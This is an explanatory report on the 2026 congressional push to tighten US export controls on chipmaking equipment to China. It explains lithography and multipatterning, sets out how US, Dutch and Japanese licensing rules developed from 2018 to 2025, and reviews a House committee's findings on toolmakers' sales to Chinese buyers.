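# The 2026 push in Congress to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment

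## Chipmaking tools and the rules for exporting them

On 9 February 2026, eight Republican and Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the Secretaries of State and Commerce to close gaps in the export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines that make computer chips. China still depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced of these machines. The members' letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks as *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026), described the tools as essential for making both the advanced chips that train and run AI models and the older kinds of chip used in Chinese weapons.

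Much of the dispute depends on specialist details of optics and law, such as how a machine prints lines a few dozen nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and how US rules can apply to a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands.

### How a factory makes a chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that in modern factories ("fabs") measures 300 millimetres across. The fab builds circuits on the wafer in layers, repeating roughly the same steps for each. A deposition tool lays a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon over the surface. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive organic material. A lithography machine, usually called a scanner, then projects the layer's design from a mask onto the resist with ultraviolet light. Developing removes some of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film left bare, often with a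 plasma of reactive gas.

Engineers inspect the wafer between printing and etching, and again after etching. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, they measure how far the printed pattern is from its proper place while it exists only in the resist. If the error is small enough, they etch the wafer; otherwise they strip the resist, recoat the wafer and print again with corrections worked out for that wafer. More measurement would give better results, but the measuring tools cost eight figures each, and extra alignment checks take up scanner time, so the fab would have to buy more scanners too.

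Other chipmaking tools also have to be very precise, though lithography gets most of the attention in Washington. US export rules, published on eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), describe equipment by what it can do. They cover etchers that cut features more than thirty times as deep as they are wide, deposition tools that fill channels less than 40 nanometres across with tungsten, and inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller.

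### Light, lenses and overlay

Two properties of a scanner set the smallest feature it can print in one exposure. One is the wavelength of its light. The other is the numerical aperture of its optics, which measures how steeply the light can converge on the wafer. The US control list uses this formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures give finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners have by far the shortest wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and none may go to China. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use longer wavelengths and come in two forms. Dry machines have air between the last lens and the wafer, while immersion machines have a film of purified water, which lets the light converge more steeply and so raises the aperture.

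The figures below come from ASML's product data. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* gives the figures for dry machines, and Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE* and *ASML Veldhoven products* reproduce those for EUV and immersion machines.

| Type of scanner | Wavelength | Resolution in one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 13 nm |
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 38 nm |
| DUV dry, argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | about 65 nm |
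| DUV dry, krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | about 110 nm and below |

The formula also explains why 45 nanometres recurs in the export rules. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect dry machine using 193-nanometre light cannot resolve features smaller than 0.25 × 193, or about 48 nanometres. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a theoretical minimum of just under 36 nanometres (the table lists the 38 achieved in practice). A 45-nanometre threshold therefore covers every modern immersion scanner but no dry DUV scanner.

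Fabs need more than one type of lithography machine. ASML says that only a chip's most complicated layers need the newest machines, and that older dry scanners, which cost less to buy and maintain, can often print the rest. Immersion machines, which ASML calls the "workhorses of the industry," print many of the demanding layers in between.

Besides resolution, chipmakers pay for overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up each layer of a chip with the one beneath it. ASML lists a 15% improvement in overlay as the first selling point of its TWINSCAN NXT:2150i. Raaijmakers reported in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips that the overlay error of ASML's best immersion scanners fell from 3 nanometres in 2010 to 1.4 nanometres, or about six silicon atoms side by side, in the NXT:2000i. The improvement matters for export policy because good overlay allows an immersion scanner to do work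 that its resolution alone would rule out.

### Multipatterning

Engineers measure the density of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. An immersion scanner that prints 38-nanometre lines with 38-nanometre gaps produces a pitch of 76 nanometres, which is far too coarse for a modern processor. The metal wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip have a pitch of 36 to 38 nanometres, and those in a 5-nanometre-class chip 30 to 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans*. The term "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing process and does not match the pitch of the wires. A fab without EUV machines has to build such a layer from several coarser patterns, a practice called multipatterning.

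In the most basic version, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and then prints and etches the lines in between. This "litho-etch-litho-etch" method halves the pitch, and more rounds reduce it further. SemiWiki, an industry website, cites a 2023 conference paper in which Chinese researchers considered using six masks for one layer of a 5-nanometre-class chip.

Overlay becomes critical here. Suppose the target pitch is 38 nanometres, with lines and gaps of 19 each. If the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 22 nanometres. With an error of 1.4 nanometres, they alternate between 17.6 and 20.4. Uneven gaps change the electrical behaviour of the wires, and a large enough error joins two wires that should be separate and ruins the chip.

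Self-aligned patterning reduces this burden on the scanner. The fab prints a line, deposits a thin film over it, and etches the film off the flat surfaces, so that film remains only on the line's two side walls. Removing the original line leaves two thin walls, each as wide as the film was thick. A second round turns the two walls into four, a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). In principle, SAQP reduces the pitch achievable with an immersion scanner from 76 nanometres to 19.

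The method requires extra steps that the arithmetic leaves out. It produces long parallel lines in regular groups, which the fab must cut into usable circuits with further exposures, and those cuts also need good overlay. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred describes how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, proposes to work within these limits. In its patent applications, SMIC targets a pitch of 24 nanometres and divides the chip into zones, using SAQP where density matters and repeated litho-etch where designers want freedom over feature size and spacing.

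A patent application doesn't prove that a company can use a technique in volume production. According to Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV*, even Intel had trouble when it tried to use self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) in volume for its 10-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware cites Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights, who thinks SAQP may get China to 5-nanometre-class chips but expects it to need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to compete beyond that.

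Multipatterning also slows production. ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2050i, an immersion scanner the company sells partly for multipatterning, can expose 295 wafers an hour. If a layer needs two exposures, the machine completes that layer on fewer than 150 wafers an hour. Each extra exposure requires more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, and any of these steps can ruin a wafer that has already been through weeks of processing. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function, tends to fall as steps are added.

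Multipatterning also makes the tools used alongside the scanner more important. Bits&Chips calls atomic layer deposition, which builds a film about one layer of atoms at a time, the key to self-aligned methods. *Advanced Patterning*, from the toolmaker Applied Materials, says well-chosen materials can create wider "landing zones" that tolerate misalignment that would otherwise reduce yield. A country that could buy immersion scanners but not advanced deposition and etching tools would struggle to make full use of the scanners, which is one reason export rules cover all three.

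### The toolmakers, their parts and their engineers

A handful of companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the trade. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography. Its two rivals are Japanese. Nikon also builds immersion scanners, while Canon concentrates on simpler machines. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, sells deposition and etching equipment and the machines that coat and develop photoresist. In the United States, Applied Materials makes a wide range of deposition and etching tools, Lam Research specialises in the same two steps, and KLA leads in inspection and measurement. Lam and Tokyo Electron dominate the market for cryogenic etching, which cuts very deep and narrow features at low temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

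China has its own toolmakers, but they are weakest in lithography. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts domestic lithography production at about 1% of China's needs. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has an immersion scanner, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it is used in production. SMIC prints its 7-nanometre chips on ASML's NXT:2000i-class scanners. Members of Congress call such equipment, which China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, a "chokepoint".

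They apply the same word to subcomponents, the parts from which toolmakers build their machines. The February letter mentions one in particular, the electrostatic chuck, a plate that holds a wafer in place with an electric charge while the tool works on it. In an etcher it also controls temperature, because a wafer that is warmer at one edge etches unevenly. The control list classifies some etchers by their chucks, with one category for chucks that have at least twenty separately adjustable temperature elements and a lower category that starts at ten. A Chinese toolmaker that can buy good chucks, light sources or lenses abroad has fewer hard problems left to solve, and according to the letter, China is using this route to replace foreign tools.

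Servicing covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates and advice, whether on site or remote. The machines need it throughout their working lives because lasers wear out and stages drift. If a scanner's overlay, the alignment between layers, worsens by even a nanometre or two, the scanner may no longer be able to print the layers it was bought for. CSIS expects an abrupt end to ASML's deliveries or servicing to reduce the output of CXMT and YMTC, China's two main makers of memory chips.

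Servicing can also include upgrades. ASML sells upgrade packages for its NXT immersion scanners and advertises that they can bring any of these machines up to the latest technology, so a scanner's model number at delivery does not determine what it can do five years later. US rules account for this by listing equipment that improves a DUV immersion scanner's resolution and overlay beyond set limits, and even equipment that raises the hourly output of certain scanners by more than 1%.

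### The basic terms of US export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR," meaning that US export law applies to it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods with a close enough link to US parts or technology.

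Whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

For the first of these BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of item a code. In 3B001 the "3" stands for electronics and the "B" for test, inspection and production equipment. Goods that are subject to the EAR but absent from the list have the label EAR99 and usually move freely. Two entries matter most for immersion scanners. Both require a smallest feature of 45 nanometres or less, and what separates them is overlay, measured between two patterns that the same machine has printed:

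- 3B001 covers scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which includes the NXT:2000i. It also covers EUV machines, because of their short wavelength.
- 3B993 covers scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres.

An immersion scanner with an overlay figure above 2.40 nanometres falls outside 3B001 and 3B993. It comes under 3B991, a broad entry for less advanced equipment whose only stated reason for control is anti-terrorism. A difference of a tenth of a nanometre can therefore change which export controls apply to a machine that costs tens of millions of dollars. 3B001 and 3B993 also cover parts, but only those "specially designed" for a listed machine.

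Export rules can depend on the destination, the buyer or the end use. The scanners in 3B001 need a licence for any shipment to Macau or to a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. This is a countrywide control, so it applies whichever Chinese company placed the order. Entity-specific controls apply only to named companies or factories, mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. Huawei, SMIC and YMTC are on it. Some entries carry a numbered footnote that imposes stricter rules, and Footnote 5 covers chipmaking equipment. Other rules depend on the end use, most importantly whether a factory produces "advanced-node" chips. Tom's Hardware summarises that threshold as logic chips below the 16/14-nanometre generation, working memory (DRAM) below 18 nanometres, and flash memory (NAND)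 with 128 layers or more.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the standard of review, so two companies subject to the same licence requirement can have very different chances of receiving a machine. Under a policy of denial, BIS refuses the application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is reason to decide otherwise, which leaves officials some discretion. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits.

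The law can also affect tools already in China. Many machines run on software that needs a licence key, and BIS treats the key like the equipment it unlocks. If a Chinese fab bought a tool when it didn't need an export licence, and BIS later imposed a licence requirement, for example by adding the fab to the Entity List, a new key for that tool would also need an export licence.

### How US rules apply to a Dutch machine

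Two doctrines extend the EAR to goods that companies make outside the United States. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR applies to a foreign-made product if controlled US-origin parts and software make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few countries under the heaviest sanctions. For example, ASML might build a scanner in the Netherlands and sell it for $60 million to a Chinese fab to which no special rule applies. The EAR would not apply if the scanner contained $12 million of controlled US parts (20%), but it would if the scanner contained $18 million (30%).

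For some equipment, BIS has cut the threshold to zero. Any controlled US content then makes a 3B993 scanner subject to US export rules if it is bound for the production of advanced-node logic chips. The zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list, as BIS notes Japan did in 2023 and the Netherlands did in 2024. This exception gives allied governments a reason to regulate these machines themselves, because otherwise the United States will.

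Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, regardless of its share of US content, if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of the rule for chipmaking tools. One applies to the most advanced tools when they are going to China or another country in the embargoed group. Another covers a much wider range, including 3B993 and 3B991 equipment, but only when the buyer has a Footnote 5 marking or the tool is going to a facility that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM chips.

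These versions can reach nearly any modern tool because of the chips inside it. Suppose ASML builds a 3B993 scanner with no American parts, but one of its circuit boards carries a chip from a foundry in Taiwan. If that foundry relies on production equipment derived from the specified US technology, as advanced foundries do, the chip meets the test, and so does the whole scanner. The scanner is then subject to the EAR if ASML knows that the buyer is a Footnote 5 company.

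For now, the consequence is mostly theoretical for the leading allied suppliers. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consultancy, notes that both equipment versions exempt shipments from Japan, and the Netherlands has the same exemption. In most cases, therefore, the Dutch government decides under Dutch law whether ASML can ship an immersion scanner from the Netherlands to China.

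## How the United States and its allies restricted tool exports, 2018 to 2025

The Dutch government's say over ASML's sales became an international issue because of a single EUV machine. In 2018 the government licensed ASML to sell the machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC.

### The EUV licence

EUV scanners already needed an export licence. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) notes that they are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member governments coordinate export restrictions on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and the Dutch had granted this one.

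US officials first looked for a way to block the sale under US law. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had audited the machine. One of their sources said its US content was below the 25% needed to bring it under US export rules.

The United States could only try to persuade the Dutch government to block ASML's sale of an EUV machine to China. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale in June 2019, and when Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not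 renew it. No EUV machine has gone to China.

The Dutch foreign ministry declined to discuss the case, so the evidence linking the pressure to the refusal comes only from unnamed officials and the order of events. But the US ambassador publicly acknowledged the pressure in January 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). Some later accounts, including Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), attribute the blocked sale to US rules from 2019. The Reuters account contradicts them, reporting that Washington lobbied the Dutch because it had found no rule that applied.

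### The US rule of October 2022

Until 2022 the United States restricted Chinese chipmakers mainly by name. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to limit advanced chip production in China as a whole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted equipment, factories and people.

BIS created a new list entry for equipment, 3B090, and required a licence to ship any of the listed tools to China. Many of them were deposition tools, such as machines that fill very narrow channels with cobalt or tungsten.

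BIS required a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was for a plant in China making advanced-node chips. Exporters also needed a licence for a chipmaking tool if they knew it would go to a Chinese chip factory but did not know whether the factory made advanced-node chips. The requirement also covered items for developing or producing chipmaking tools and their parts in China, so it affected Chinese toolmakers that bought American components. BIS would presume denial in all these cases.

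The restriction on people also covered goods outside US jurisdiction. American citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to ship or service foreign-made equipment, or to help someone else ship it, if the work would support advanced-node production in China. An American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker could therefore break US law by repairing a Japanese machine in Shanghai without a licence.

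BIS expected the three measures to produce about 80 extra licence applications a year. It extended them to Macau in January 2023.

The October 2022 rule did not apply if ASML built a scanner in the Netherlands with little US content and sent Dutch engineers to install it. Companies that commented on the rule complained that allied governments had imposed nothing similar, and warned that foreign customers would "design out" American products to avoid US jurisdiction. BIS replied that it was still seeking agreement through Wassenaar, but that the security concerns were too urgent to wait.

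### Japanese and Dutch licensing, 2023 and 2024

Japan and the Netherlands then adopted their own controls. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, used for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. The list included immersion scanners with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres.

The Dutch rule, which took effect on 1 September 2023, was narrower. It covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, along with some deposition equipment. Licences allowed ASML to keep delivering these scanners until the end of the year, which is why Fortune dates the Dutch controls to January 2024.

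Both rules list types of equipment and do not name China or any Chinese company. Officials decide on individual applications, usually without publishing their reasons. CSIS describes the steps both governments took as significant and "often discreet," partly a response to US pressure and partly an effort to avoid Chinese retaliation.

The Dutch list left out two widely used ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, whose overlay is between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* added immersion scanners with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres, including these two, to the countrywide controls. For the less accurate scanners, with an overlay above 1.50 nanometres, it also cut the de minimis threshold to zero if the machine was going to an advanced logic factory.

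The October 2023 rule changed several other things:

- BIS abolished entry 3B090 and moved its contents into the older entries 3B001 and 3B002, adding more etching, deposition, heat-treatment and cleaning tools as well as equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks.
- The licence requirement now applied to every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.
- American staff of companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries no longer needed a licence for most of the support work restricted in 2022.

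The last change removed the problem for the American engineer in Shanghai. BIS said it did not want to stop Americans from working for companies in closely allied countries. The change helped foreign toolmakers much more than American ones, because American toolmakers' machines and spare parts remained subject to the EAR no matter who did the work.

BIS also gave US and allied toolmakers a temporary licence for less restricted parts so they had time to replace suppliers in China and other embargoed countries, and later extended it to 31 December 2026. Western toolmakers evidently relied on Chinese suppliers too, and some needed years to replace them.

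By April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune. The Dutch did not impose a general ban on such servicing. ASML still had contracts to maintain scanners in Chinese factories in April 2026, when the first version of the MATCH Act put those contracts at risk, according to Tom's Hardware.

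The Dutch government extended its licensing rule to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in September 2024. The US zero threshold does not apply when the exporting country has its own export controls on the scanner, so the main decision on these machines then passed from the US government to the Dutch government.

### The US rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced two linked rules. The first added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also marked sixteen entries, nine of them new, with Footnote 5, which applies US rules to a wide range of foreign-made tools, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The second created the two versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking equipment.

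BIS said it had returned to the issue of foreign-made tools because Chinese companies of concern kept buying equipment made outside the United States that still depended on US technology. The agency told exporters to treat any tool containing a chip as a likely product of that technology until they had checked.

The new rules also tightened several definitions, including that of advanced DRAM. BIS had classed DRAM as advanced if its half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuit lines are packed, was 18 nanometres or less. Manufacturers could stay above that threshold and still fit more memory into the same area by using more compact cells or stacking layers. BIS replaced the test with limits on the area of a memory cell (0.0019 square micrometres) and on memory density (0.288 gigabits per square millimetre). It also added controls on etchers that make the vertical connections in stacked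 high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

The United States also imposed a broader restriction, requiring a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List that would help a company based in China develop or produce chipmaking equipment, even if another manufacturer first built the item into a foreign-made component. The restriction did not cover parts that are not on the list, known as EAR99 items, although supplying them to a toolmaker on the Entity List might still require a licence. Japanese or German parts with no relevant US connection were not subject to the EAR.

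At the same time, BIS relaxed its controls on seven kinds of equipment, including the less accurate immersion scanners, by moving them from 3B001 to a new entry, 3B993. In October 2023 BIS had said the tools it was adding to the list were, with limited exceptions, used only for advanced chips. Fourteen months later it concluded that these seven also had legitimate uses in making older chips and did "not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial." US controls on the less accurate scanners now depend on who the buyer is and what its factory makes. The MATCH Act, as introduced, would have put immersion scanners back under a countrywide control.

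Because such a control works only if the seller knows what happens inside the factory, BIS published eight new warning signs that exporters must resolve before they ship. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a request to service a tool modified for more advanced work after its export. A third is a physical connection between an older factory and an advanced one, since wafers could pass between them. BIS treats the two buildings as one unless the exporter can show that the older factory is separate.

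BIS still allowed some trade with listed companies. A new licence exception lets exporters send older types of equipment to certain listed factories that do not make advanced-node chips. Exporters must give 45 days' notice and confirm each year how the factory is using the equipment. Only one listed organisation qualified at first, but BIS expected 306 shipment notices a year. Exporters cannot use the exception to maintain more advanced tools that the factory already owns.

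### The allied exemption and the position of US firms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted most shipments by ASML and Tokyo Electron from the two new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the 33 exempt countries, which include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom but not South Korea or Taiwan. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checked on 2 March 2026, still contained the list.

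The exemption differs between the two versions of the rule. The most advanced tools need a US licence for any buyer in China, but a company shipping them from a listed country does not have to apply to BIS unless it or its ultimate parent is based in China or another embargoed country. An unlisted country can get the same treatment by adopting equivalent controls.

For sales to Footnote 5 companies, BIS also considers where the seller has its headquarters. For example, a Japanese toolmaker shipping from a factory in Malaysia, which is not on the list, needs a US licence only for equipment in 3B993, while an American toolmaker shipping from there needs one for a much wider range of tools, including many older types. An American company therefore cannot avoid the stricter rules by moving production to Southeast Asia.

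BIS justified the exemption by saying that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME means semiconductor manufacturing equipment). It did not require them to have used that authority, so a listed country keeps its exemption even if its controls are weaker than those of the United States.

Since 2023, Japan and the Netherlands have both imposed licence requirements on immersion scanners, even though, according to BIS, Wassenaar had not yet adopted such a control. This suggests that CSIS's more pessimistic view, that the two countries cannot control items not already on the Wassenaar list, is too strong. CSIS is more persuasive on the practical obstacles, which include the legislative work needed for new controls and resentment of US pressure.

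US firms face tighter restrictions than their foreign rivals mainly because the US government regulates sales to certain customers as well as sales of certain equipment. If Lam Research and Tokyo Electron each offered SMIC an etcher that appears on neither country's list of advanced equipment, Lam would need a US licence because SMIC is on the Entity List. Tokyo Electron would need no licence from either government to ship a Japanese-built machine from Japan with little US content. Lam would also need permission to send American replacement parts, while Tokyo Electron could send Japanese ones without it.

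The table below shows the export restrictions at the start of 2026 for a firm shipping its own products from its home country. It assumes that the Dutch and Japanese products contain too little US content to come under the de minimis rule.

| Seller | To a factory on the Entity List | To an unlisted factory |
|---|---|---|
| US firm | **Sales:** US licence for almost any tool. **Servicing:** US licence for almost any part, software update or software key. | **Sales:** US licence for tools under countrywide control, and for other tools if the factory makes advanced-node chips or the seller cannot tell. **Servicing:** similar tests for parts and software. |
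| Dutch firm | **Sales:** no EUV; Dutch licence for immersion scanners with overlay of 2.40 nm or better and for other listed tools; no licence for the rest. **Servicing:** allowed, with a Dutch licence for anything on the control list. | Same licensing rules. |
| Japanese firm | **Sales:** Japanese licence for the 23 listed types of tool; generally none for the rest. **Servicing:** allowed, with a Japanese licence for anything on the control list. | Same licensing rules. |

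The Dutch and Japanese rules are the same in both columns, but decisions on applications may differ. Officials can refuse an application because of who the buyer is, and both governments have limited what their companies may supply to advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese firms have the clearest advantage in selling equipment below their governments' thresholds, which they can supply to SMIC without applying for permission, and in maintaining tools already installed.

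BIS recognised foreign competition in one part of the December 2024 rule. If a tool needs a licence to be sold to a Footnote 5 company, but an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, BIS will normally judge the application case by case. This gives the American seller a chance of approval, but its foreign competitor doesn't have to apply.

### Foreign-owned factories in China

Foreign companies own several of the most advanced chip factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, both produce there. The October 2022 rule would have cut them off from new tools if BIS had treated them like Chinese firms. Instead, BIS decided to review applications for factories with US or partner-country owners case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the owner's compliance plans. It also issued one-year authorisation letters so that supplies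 could continue.

Companies asked for something more permanent than the letters. In October 2023 BIS agreed that the letters were only a "short-term bridge" and pointed to the Validated End-User programme, which lets approved factories receive specified items without a separate licence for each shipment. Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants already had that status, and the same month BIS widened their authorisations to cover more chipmaking equipment, with no expiry date.

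The US government reversed course in August 2025, when BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of the year. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not what they needed to expand capacity or upgrade technology. CSIS reports that both companies have since received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. They again depend on annual permission, much as they did in 2022, even though they have to plan investments that last a decade or more.

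### The affiliates rule

Entity List restrictions traditionally applied to the organisation named on the list, not to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed chipmaker could therefore set up a new company, and US toolmakers could treat it as an unlisted buyer until BIS added it too. The toolmakers still had to check whether the new company's factory would make advanced-node chips.

BIS changed this on 29 September 2025. Under the affiliates rule, Entity List restrictions apply automatically to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If SMIC owned 30% of a new factory and YMTC owned 20%, the factory would be covered even though neither had a majority. For a US toolmaker, the rule moved such factories from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. It restricted Dutch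 and Japanese sellers much less, because their governments' licensing rules do not depend on the Entity List.

The rule had large effects outside the tool trade. According to CSIS, US pressure related to the rule contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes older types of chips. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting chip shortages disrupted supply chains as far away as Mexico, where Honda had to shut down production.

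The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS had justified it on security grounds, but suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in Busan, South Korea. In exchange, China agreed to suspend export controls on rare earths and related measures that it had announced on 9 October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

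The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prolonged it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, for the state-run Global Times, that China had announced matching two-month extensions of its pauses on additional tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against 11 other companies. As of 6 December 2026, a subsidiary of a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List is not subject to the list's restrictions merely because of who owns it. The affiliates rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

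## What Congress found about China's tool purchases in 2025

Eight days after BIS announced the affiliates rule, the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), with figures on how much equipment China had bought under the earlier rules. The committee found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion in 2024 with the world's five leading toolmakers, and that most of the money came from state-owned companies.

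The members of Congress who signed the February 2026 letter relied on this investigation, on a November 2025 House hearing, and on Financial Times reporting that Chinese factories were upgrading imported lithography machines.

### The toolmakers' sales records

Over eleven months the committee collected data from Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together hold 80–85% of the world market. The companies supplied figures for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, including details of their thirty largest customers in China. The committee assumed the data were accurate. It showed each company the findings about it and took some of the replies into account.

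The $38 billion total is rough because the companies' fiscal years end at different times and the committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates. It includes services as well as machines, and appears to include sales to foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's.

The revenue totals in the table below come from *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) written testimony for the November hearing. The percentages come from *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the last column comes from the committee's report.

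| Toolmaker | Revenue from China, 2024 | China's share of revenue | Sales to buyers already under US restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research | over $20 billion | 36%, 41% and 42% | $0.79 billion |
| ASML | over $11.5 billion | 36% | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | over $5.5 billion | 44% | $1.23 billion |

China's spending with the five companies rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, and its share of their revenue went from about 25% to 39%. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, so they made up the lost revenue by shipping Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. The committee's percentages are consistent with this, since they imply that revenue from outside China fell from about $69 billion to $59 billion over the two years, while revenue from China rose by $15 billion. The backlog doesn't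 explain why Chinese companies had ordered so many tools.

Each of the five toolmakers also said it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not dispute this or accuse any company of a violation, though it had not looked for violations. It blamed the sales on gaps in the rules.

The committee argued that the toolmakers could manage without the Chinese market. It quoted Peter Wennink, who said in November 2022, when he was ASML's chief executive, that if China were excluded, chipmakers would build their factories elsewhere and ASML's outlook for 2030 would not change much. But he said this before China's share of the five companies' revenue had climbed to 39%.

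### Restricted and state-owned buyers

The House Select Committee on the CCP called a buyer "restricted" if it or a known affiliate was on any of three US lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and a Defense Department list of companies linked to China's military. Only the Entity List controls exports, so many sales to "restricted" buyers needed no US licence.

Five restricted companies were among the thirty largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker: SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn. The committee linked all five to Huawei. But the United States added SwaySure, PST and SiEn to its lists only in December 2024, after most of the sales in the data had taken place.

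The difference between American and foreign toolmakers depends on the date used to decide which customers count as restricted. Companies restricted by February 2025 provided 20% of worldwide revenue in 2024 for two of the American toolmakers combined, and 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. If only companies already restricted at the time of sale are counted, the shares fall to 2% and 9%. This suggests that US licensing limited American firms' sales once a customer was listed, while their foreign competitors could usually keep selling.

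Between 2022 and 2024, sales to companies already under restrictions fell by 56% at the three American toolmakers and more than tripled at ASML and Tokyo Electron. A footnote in the report lists a 16% increase for the American toolmakers, but the dollar amounts and percentages in the main text are consistent with each other and show a decline.

Lam's sales figures suggest one way China's chip industry got around the Entity List. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, to roughly $400 million, while its sales to companies that the United States had not yet restricted, but would by February 2025, rose from about $400 million to $3.3 billion. The committee suspected that new companies were taking over the work of listed ones, and said that Lam "may have" redirected sales to the new ones. The figures fit that explanation, but they would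 look much the same if several new factories had been buying their first tools.

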